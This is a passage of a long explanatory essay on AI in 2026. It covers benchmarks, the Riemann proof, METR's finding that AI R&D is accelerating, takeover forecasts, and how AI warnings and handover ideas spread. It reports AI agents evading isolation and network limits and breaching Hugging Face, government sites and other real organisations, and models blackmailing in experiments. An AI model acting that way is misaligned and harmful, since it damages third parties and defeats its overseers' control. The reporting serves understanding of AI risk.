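| 5 November | AI was helping Anthropic to improve its models about twice as fast as before | Daniel Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano shortened their forecasts; Ramez Naam objected | Gained: the idea of an intelligence explosion |
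| 20 November | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis | Mathematicians verified the proof; Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against handing society to AI | Lost: the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know |

### Hacking and hard benchmarks

In early 2026, the whole technology world seemed preoccupied on some days with updates to METR's graph of how long a task AI can complete, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026). The mood went from "feverish to panicked" in February, when the latest results showed that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete, half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours.

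Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. Holding back a product that customers would pay for is a more convincing warning than signing a statement, but it is also good advertising, because it shows investors how capable the company's models are.

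Forecasters had trouble saying how large the jump was. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's score on a general index of AI ability into METR's measure and gets 87 hours, or more than two working weeks. METR itself would say only that the figure was at least 16 hours. Its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer, so it could not confirm or refute the higher estimate.

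Other tests were also becoming too easy to measure progress. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that leading models in October 2025 correctly answered about a quarter of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields. The models also solved about a quarter of the problems on FrontierMath, which take experts hours or days. On FrontierMath's separate top tier, the best model scored about 5 per cent in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version of that tier, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, declared the tier finished as a test.

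AI improved almost as quickly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5 per cent in March. In September, Astra scored 62.7 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used the same supporting software for every company's model. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's memory. The 62.7 per cent score is the fair comparison with March, although the higher score circulated widely.

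Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of claims about language models, disputed that Astra was artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work. The ARC Prize Foundation wasn't claiming that it was. Marcus had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so his doubts about AI's abilities didn't mean he was unconcerned about the companies. Many people had argued after GPT-5 that progress had stalled, and the high scores made that position very hard to maintain. The scores were much weaker evidence of whether the models could do an ordinary job.

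OpenAI's own classification of Astra had more immediate consequences. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached "critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety rules, and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra had. Two days later it began to release the model, with a public version that refuses requests for advanced hacking. People who trust such refusals could take the release as proof that safety rules work, while those who don't could point out that OpenAI put the model on sale the same week it called it critically dangerous.

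The debate also drew on a series of cybersecurity incidents whose causes were hard to determine. In October, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the field had "probably" had its worst day ever when news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by much of the web, leaked a day before the fix was ready. A month later he reported another rise in failures, most of which came with assurances that there had been no attack. AI traffic had overloaded some systems, and urgent fixes had crashed others. These incidents made AI feel disruptive to people who had never read a benchmark, but few of them are evidence about loss of control.

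### What the Riemann proof established

In December 2025, it was still news when AI solved a single open math problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covers a Swiss mathematician's report that GPT-5 had independently answered an open question, though the result had not yet been peer reviewed. Since September 2026, people using AI have solved hundreds of long-standing problems, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a stepping stone to the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis.

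Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros at the negative even numbers are easy to locate. Riemann conjectured that all the others have a real part of exactly one half, which puts them on a straight line in the plane of complex numbers. Mathematicians have proved many other results by assuming he was right.

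The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is very probably correct. Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics. A small part of Lean, the kernel, tests whether every step follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. On 21 November the Mathlib Initiative, which builds a shared library of checked mathematics, and the organisation that develops Lean certified both the proof and the statement of the theorem, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The statement needed checking because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would also have passed the kernel's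 tests. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors, as Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

Nobody, including Alpöge, yet understands the whole argument. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president told the BBC that the institute drew up its rules in "a pre-AI era" and has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some newspapers also repeated as fact a joke that the work ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge apologised for the joke.

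Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said that OpenAI's October proof combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the Riemann proof seemed completely different at first glance. If he is right, it is difficult to keep arguing in the debate about AI risk that language models only rearrange what people have written. But Alpöge directed the search for about six weeks, and mathematical proofs can be checked automatically, unlike most work. A correct proof also doesn't show whether a model would accept being switched off.

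Even so, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, responded that we should not agree to hand society over to AI, according to the Albanian news site Albeu. Anthropic then asked rival laboratories to agree on common safety limits until better monitoring and control tools were available. The achievement was Anthropic's own and came in the week its shares began trading.

### AI research by AI

Irving John Good's intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI, so evidence about whether AI can do this matters more to the argument than any exam result. Until November, most of this evidence came from the AI companies. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", able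 to do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days.

METR's staff then spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The main conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

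The method is fairly simple. Anthropic combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, using its own version of an index that Epoch AI devised. METR plotted these scores by date and compared the slope before October 2025 with the slope after it. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so Anthropic had made roughly two years of earlier progress in one. The result depends partly on models that the public has never used. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 using fewer of them, and Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.)

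METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. A doubling is the best single estimate, but the public evidence also fits a modest speed-up.

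The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. It guessed that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly to assist researchers, and said that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated those estimates as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought, and because a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to finish.

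Outsiders can check little of this. METR let Anthropic remove non-public information as a condition of access, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason, but it also suits a company about to sell shares. METR does not accept payment for such work but does use computing credits that the companies supply, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

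Anthropic had also promised to act by the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, as Rodriguez describes it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely. In August it said its models had not reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement shows how much discretion a company has when it decides for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold.

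### The forecasts of November

Forecasters reacted within days. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up such an AI. They also put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. In April, the same group had already brought forward Kokotajlo's best guess for an AI that could replace a company's programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

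They start from METR's two figures. If AI accounts for about 80 per cent of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone brings the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level, which is the number they use. In *AI 2027*, their fictional scenario, AI reaches that effect five months later. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large an effect by November. They then extended the trends in several ways. Continuing the recent rate of improvement in research judgement pointed to the second half of 2027, Anthropic's figures on automation pointed to late 2027, and employees' reports of their own productivity pointed to mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the middle result was February 2027.

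Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland moved his median forecast from about 2030 to 2027 and wrote that he was "very worried" humanity might no longer control its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi also reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, spoke of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months" and called for a pause. Predictions of a takeover within months had been fringe in 2025, but this warning came from Christiano, whom many AI researchers regard as careful.

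Most of these announcements, which all came within one fortnight, depended on the same METR report, so they were not separate confirmations. Lifland and his colleagues call it their biggest single source, and others were responding to it. An error in METR's reading of the data, which Anthropic has largely hidden, would therefore affect them all. Lifland's group also could not determine why its model had been wrong, and it published quickly while warning of possible errors.

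Zvi agreed with the direction of these changes but not their size. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and thought many people were belatedly reacting to things the companies had been saying for months. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, saw strong evidence that AI would fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. Others had treated these as a single conclusion. Progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI produced enough extra research to bring about a further, faster improvement, even with a fixed supply of computing power. Good assumed this would happen, but METR's finding that AI is already helping does not establish it.

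The technology writer Ramez Naam made the most damaging reply in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the forecasts rest on neat tasks that a computer can mark, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI struggling with messy work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which hasn't released the same detail and is where METR found the acceleration. Still, anyone who expects full automation of research in 2027 needs to explain why the gap between benchmarks and actual work was growing in 2026.

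### Failures outside the laboratory

Before 2026, the best-known evidence that AI might resist its makers came from experiments. In some, according to the American broadcaster TVW, models tried to blackmail fictional supervisors to avoid being shut down. Critics could answer that researchers had written the scenario and kept adjusting it until the model did something alarming.

After studying the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR warned in May 2026 that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026). The word "plausibly" was an honest qualification, but it made the warning easy to ignore.

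The break-in at Hugging Face came two months later, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI believed it had isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them.

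These events are stronger evidence against the laboratory objection than any experiment could be. The victim was a real company that had not agreed to take part, and it reported the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, so nobody could accuse a safety researcher of staging it. OpenAI also had strong commercial reasons to prevent the intrusion and failed to do so.

Anthropic then revealed on 30 July that three of its models, one of them used only internally, had breached three real organisations during tests that went back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. Albeu lists hacks of government websites in the United States and Australia among the deceptive behaviour that OpenAI and Anthropic have seen in their agents. The Australian case involved Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, so it gave people with no interest in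 software companies a reason to pay attention.

Sceptics had two replies. The first was that the companies had misconfigured their tests, so the people who set them up were to blame for the failures. Anthropic gave this explanation for its own incidents, and Narayanan and Kapoor reported that most security practitioners took a similar view of the Hugging Face break-in. Misconfiguration explains well how the agents could get out, but not why 700 agents chose to do so, or why they attacked anyone afterwards. People will also keep making such mistakes, so a safety case that depends on their never doing so is weak.

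The second reply was that the breaches did no lasting damage. That is a fair point against anyone who presented them as a near miss for humanity, since OpenAI stopped its agents once it had identified them. But even a sceptic should worry that for about a week OpenAI did not know there was anything to stop.

### From "pause" to "pace"

The companies first responded by interrupting some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. Neither company had done anything comparable in response to the 2023 pause letter. The pauses were short, and each company set its own terms, but they undermined the old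 claim that competition made any pause impossible.

The language of the debate also changed in September. Employees of AI companies titled an open letter "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety measures could catch up. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them and coordinate their speed, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others.

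The phrase spread quickly among people with different plans. Altman said he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". The Indian Express reported that Google DeepMind also supported the call. By November McCandlish was referring to Anthropic's "commitment to pacing the frontier", while Lifland and his colleagues asked companies to pause or substantially "pace" their work (the quotation marks are theirs).

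"Pace" is easier to agree to than "pause" because it doesn't specify a speed. As with the one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023, people can endorse it without deciding how much they would give up. It is also harder to check, because outsiders can in principle see whether a company has stopped training but need a measure and a limit to tell whether it is going slowly enough. Zvi reported that OpenAI later published one possible measure, the "perplexity" of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower number means a stronger model. A shared measure would be useful, but nobody has agreed on a limit.

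Several prominent people rejected the call, including Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Trump. Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. His example suggests that a single company can be careful, but that doesn't help if a rival is less careful. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence and fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown. TVW quoted him arguing that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will stand between people and their information. On that view, a slowdown agreed among a handful of American companies would add to the danger.

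In late September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models that involved giving them tools. The Press Trust of India attributed the pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press attributed it to agents that had probed US government sites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given. OpenAI chose to lose money over something close to the alignment problem, and this is the strongest evidence from the year that a company had changed its behaviour as well as its language.

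On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, with five elements he thought AI legislation should contain. In a separate post, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked for safeguards that keep up with progress. Both companies said, according to Albeu, that they had voluntarily taken "costly" steps to delay their most advanced models, and both wanted standards that would push competitors to do the same.

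In the same month, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The companies may well have been holding back something stronger, since METR had seen three unreleased Claude models. But METR measured how fast models were improving inside Anthropic, and delaying a release does not slow that improvement.

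## Why do some warnings and ideas about AI spread while others do not?

Within two and a half years, three researchers left leading AI companies and explained on X why they were worried. Jan Leike, a head of safety research at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, and his post warning that "the world is in peril" drew about 1 million. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his post passed 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

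Coxon was the least known of the three. He was 27, worked on the early stages of training models and had barely used his X account before. Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate* reports that his post later passed 170 million views. X adds a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so one person can account for several views, and a view doesn't mean that the person agreed. The story also spread well beyond X. CNN, CBS and Fox News interviewed Coxon, the musician Sheryl Crow mentioned him on Instagram, and the gossip site TMZ asked the actor Matt Damon about human extinction.

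### What set Coxon's post apart

Lichtenberg exaggerates slightly in calling Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. In his best-known line, Leike complained about his employer's priorities, and Sharma warned of peril from AI and other things. Coxon, by contrast, wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is over. Readers can understand that sentence without knowing what alignment is. Coxon was also reporting what the developers think, so readers could be alarmed without first judging the argument.

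Coxon's colleagues then confirmed what he had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70 per cent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown (The Free Press Journal, *Meet Jacob Coxon*). These replies made it hard to claim that Coxon had misunderstood his colleagues. But they came when the post was already spreading, so they better explain why the story lasted than why it took off.

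Coxon also gave up money, which made him harder to accuse of promoting Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. This can't fully explain why his warning spread, because Geoffrey Hinton gave up a well-paid job in 2023 and reached fewer people.

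Two explanations concern the audience. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that the public wasn't receptive to earlier warnings, but that the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's results in mathematics had changed this by September. Lichtenberg also points to the public's growing hostility to data centres, which became a majority view only around the time Sharma resigned. Someone angry about her electricity bill can share a post that accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives without believing in superintelligence. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing.

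Critics suspected that the thread was part of a campaign. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) pointed out that three prominent advocates, including Daniel Kokotajlo, reposted it within 15 minutes, and that Coxon had arranged an exclusive with The Wall Street Journal. AI researcher Ben Goertzel blamed a "well orchestrated media manipulation strategy" in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). The technology publication Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm had tried to book Coxon an interview for 9 September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when asked on Fox News whether he had worked with third parties. He gave a fuller account in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, saying he had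 decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice.

So he had help, but advocates try to promote warnings all the time. Lambert regards this kind of coordination as normal practice and thinks nobody involved expected the post to spread so far.

The remaining possible explanation is chance. An early repost from the right account, or a quiet hour on X, could have made the difference between 1 million views and 100 million. The three posts differ in at least half a dozen ways, so nobody can say how much each difference mattered. The state of the audience probably explains why some warning broke through in the autumn of 2026, but it doesn't explain why that warning was Coxon's.

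### How agreement feeds on itself

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how a belief can keep spreading without new evidence, a process they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily an example comes to mind. When someone mentions a danger in public, others think of it more easily, judge it more likely, and mention it in turn. People also join in for social reasons, repeating a view or hiding their doubts to stay on good terms with those around them.

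Lichtenberg points out that the original claim may well be true. Social pressure had probably also been holding back Coxon's claim. Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he believes he only said in public what AI researchers say to each other in private. If he is right, some of the information that spread in September was already known among AI researchers.

Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a related model, the information cascade, in 1992. It applies even if no one is biased or afraid of disapproval. Suppose a warning is initially as likely to be sound as not, and people decide one after another whether it is sound. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Each can see what earlier people decided, but not their evidence.

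The first person follows her own evidence, so the second can infer it from her decision. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he decides the same way. If it disagrees, they cancel out, and we can assume that he follows his own. Either way, everyone after him can infer his evidence from his decision.

If the first two people made the same decision, the third knows of two pieces of evidence on that side. Her single piece can't outweigh them, so she copies the others even if she privately disagrees. Because she would have copied them either way, the fourth person learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position she was, so he copies too, and so does everyone after him. If the first two made different decisions, their evidence cancels out and the third person decides as if she were the first.

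The first two people are both right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In the remaining 42 per cent of cases they disagree, and the process restarts with the same odds. So 9 out of every 58 cascades are wrong, or about 16 per cent. That is better than the 30 per cent error rate of someone who judges alone. But almost all the evidence in a cascade stays private, and if a hundred people pooled theirs and went with the majority, they would almost never be wrong.

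In this model, an onlooker who sees the first three people agree should be about 84 per cent confident that they are right. She should be no more confident when three million people agree, because everyone after the second was copying. Likewise, when everyone ignores a warning, that is no stronger evidence against it than the first three people ignoring it. The number of people a warning reaches is therefore weak evidence of whether it is right, and this applies to both Sharma's million views and Coxon's 170 million.

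One well-informed person can break a cascade. Someone whose evidence is right 90 per cent of the time should trust it even when it contradicts the first two decisions. Anyone who knows how well informed she is then has a reason to consult their own evidence again. By this logic, Hubinger's reply deserved more weight than any number of reposts as evidence of what Anthropic's researchers believe. It is much weaker evidence about extinction itself, since nobody has a track record of predicting that.

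Early luck still seems to matter in practice, even though people on X don't decide one at a time in a fixed order, and they share posts for many reasons besides thinking them true. In an experiment published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were divided into eight groups and could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. Songs popular with people who saw no counts rarely did badly in these groups, and unpopular ones rarely did well, but otherwise the same song could succeed in one group and fail in another. Nobody can test this for Coxon's post in September 2026, but it might have been ignored if its early luck had been different.

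### Ideas that relieve an inner conflict

A cascade can amplify almost any claim. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* is about which claims people are ready to accept. Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues that ideas often spread because they relieve an inner conflict. He draws on predictive processing, a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs cause discomfort much as prediction errors do, and people welcome an idea that removes it, whether or not the idea is true.

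He thinks AI produces five such conflicts, which are strongest among people who work on it or are close to those who do:

- Most people who build advanced AI know the arguments that it is dangerous, and they also want to be the heroes of their own stories.
- Even if nobody dies, it is sad to think that machines will outdo us at the things we take pride in.
- Extinction is so dreadful to think about that people are glad of any reason to dismiss it or see it differently.
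- People want to be on the winning side of history, so they are drawn to whatever looks inevitable.
- Centuries of experience suggest that technology makes life better, which is hard to square with warnings about AI.

From this he predicts the rise of "successionism", his name for ideologies in which AI's replacement of humanity is good, heroic or at least inevitable. Such an ideology would resolve all five conflicts at once, because AI builders who believed it could see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and the future as good even without humans.

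Many of the ideas that could lead people to welcome AI replacing humans already exist. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children". Others argue that preferring humans to digital minds is a prejudice like racism, or that humans are too cruel or stupid to deserve the future. Kulveit adds that chatbots can spread these ideas themselves, since a chatbot persona that claims to be conscious may win people's sympathy and help.

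He believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay is about how to resist it. He wants better arguments for keeping humans in charge, and he warns against two weak ones. The first, that AI is incapable, will fail as AI improves. The second, that AI could never matter morally, is unsound in his view, and AI systems will argue against it. He mainly hopes that knowing about the process works as a "weak antibody". He suggests that anyone who comes across a surprisingly neat answer to their worries about AI, especially one that makes them the hero, should stop and think, and he also recommends a walk in nature.

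The theory does not easily explain why Coxon's message spread further than any comforting idea about AI that year, since it relieved nobody's discomfort. Kulveit could fairly reply that most of the people who shared it don't build AI and had no such conflict to resolve, but then the theory covers only a small community. The theory also applies just as well to his own side, because people who believe that humanity is in danger and that few others can see it also have a story in which they are the hero.

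### The handover debate

In the autumn of 2026, a year after Kulveit's essay, Silicon Valley argued openly about whether people should eventually hand control to AI. In *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay with a note that its views are the author's own, Dean Ball describes a future he doesn't welcome. He says people in the industry mostly whisper about it or leave it unsaid. He imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates and allocates capital better than people can. Humans only slow the company down, so its managers have every reason to step back. If this happens everywhere, humans will no longer run the economy, and perhaps not much else either.

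Axios reported in November that some Anthropic employees thought humans would and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*. Anthropic disputed this. Sam Altman said that curing cancer in exchange for all our "agency and control and voice in the future" would be "a terrible sales pitch". Common Dreams reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta, in his post after the Riemann proof, rejected a "handover" of society and questioned whether superintelligence was inevitable.

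Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* set his denial beside his late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. His rivals understandably found the remark useful, although predicting something is not the same as endorsing it.

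This is mixed evidence for Kulveit's argument. If Ball and Axios are right, an expectation that humans will give up control had taken hold among the people who, by Kulveit's account, feel the most conflict, and much of it was a belief that this outcome was inevitable. The writer Ruxandra Teslo told The New York Times that people who create AI feel helpless, and that some want an outside force to stop them. But the heads of leading companies competed to disown the idea, and none defended it in public. The word that caught on, "handoverism", was popular mainly with opponents of the idea. Successionism may appeal to people inside AI laboratories, but anyone who needs customers or votes has reason to avoid it.

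Ball's argument also points to a rival explanation, that an employee who expects a handover may simply have noticed the competition. In his example, managers give up control because their competitors have done so, whether or not they believe this is good for humanity. Zvi takes this view of the problem in *Being Against Handoverism*. He opposes a handover but thinks every known way of avoiding one after building superintelligence is unstable or worse, so the only alternative is not to build it. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, wants humans to keep control by using trusted AI to monitor other AI systems. Zvi replies that this would require a cap on the pace of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set one.

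The Center for AI Safety tried to counter one of successionism's ingredients by publishing a paper in favour of "neutralization", which means designing AI systems so that nobody has grounds to claim that they deserve rights. Zvi thought this was a terrible idea that would damage alignment and make AI systems our adversaries. The Center is proposing to prevent AI from mattering morally, rather than denying that it could.

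### Anger and short labels

Social media companies also influence which ideas spread, because their software decides what people see. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared the feeds Twitter's software ranked for users in February 2023 with the same users' chronological feeds. The ranking boosted right-leaning accounts more than others, whichever party the user supported, and boosted Elon Musk's account disproportionately. It made official accounts, such as those of governments and mainstream news outlets, less visible. A summary of the paper attributes most of the right-wing advantage to provocative content and interactions with Musk.

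Amnesty International (2025) examined X's published ranking code and concluded that it favours posts that provoke heated reactions. After the 2024 murders in Southport, England, inflammatory posts spread widely on X even when they were entirely false, and they contributed to racist riots.

Neither study covers AI or 2026. But if X still ranks posts in roughly this way, a calm warning from an institute starts at a disadvantage. The 2023 statement on extinction risk accused nobody, while Coxon accused two famous companies of gambling with our lives. His angry critics also helped spread his claim, because they had to repeat it to denounce it.

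Labels are even easier to copy than accusations. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly* (Palladium, 2023) describes a dinner party where the writer called AI a promising technology that would "probably kill us all". An executive replied, "I didn't know you were a doomer!" The word let the other guests classify him before he had given any argument. It covers both people who think extinction is nearly certain and people who put the chance at one in ten, though the two groups want quite different things. Coxon told an interviewer that he is "definitely a doomer" if the word means someone who thinks "we're going to die if we don't change what we're doing".

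"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Holod's *СМИ* (2025), a Russian news report, says that in June 2025 Axios reported figures of 20 per cent for Musk and 10 to 25 per cent for Amodei, and asked readers whether they would board a plane with such odds. A number is easy to repeat and compare, but people tend to forget what it refers to. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Williams's assumes that governments and companies do nothing, while other people give no date and include outcomes short of extinction. Lambert objects in particular to grouping these lesser outcomes with extinction. He considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously.

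The phrase "stochastic parrot" helped the other side of the debate. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined it in 2021, in the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google. It describes a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability ("stochastic" means governed by chance) without reference to their meaning. Much of the paper is about the environmental impact of large models and the biases in their training data, but the phrase spread without those points and became a way to say that AI isn't really intelligent. That claim looked much weaker after the Riemann proof, though the proof has no bearing on what the paper says about environmental impact and bias.

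A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* turned one of Kulveit's arguments into slogans such as "Let our children decide AI". Kulveit had written that some future humanity might want to hand over to AI, but that humans should first become much wiser, individually and together. The slogan is easier to remember but drops the condition about wisdom. Another commenter warned that catchy phrases can polarise people, and preferred institutions that do their work without slogans, just as bakers don't have to advertise that their bread contains no anthrax.

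### What memetics leaves out

These explanations are easier to apply afterwards than beforehand. We can say that an idea spread because it suited its audience, or failed because it didn't, so no outcome can prove the explanation wrong. Kulveit concedes that he can't predict which mixture of successionist ideas will win, but his theory could still be tested. Researchers could ask people at AI companies how torn they feel about their work, then check a year later whether those who felt most torn were the most likely to have taken up successionist ideas. If they weren't, that would be evidence against his theory.

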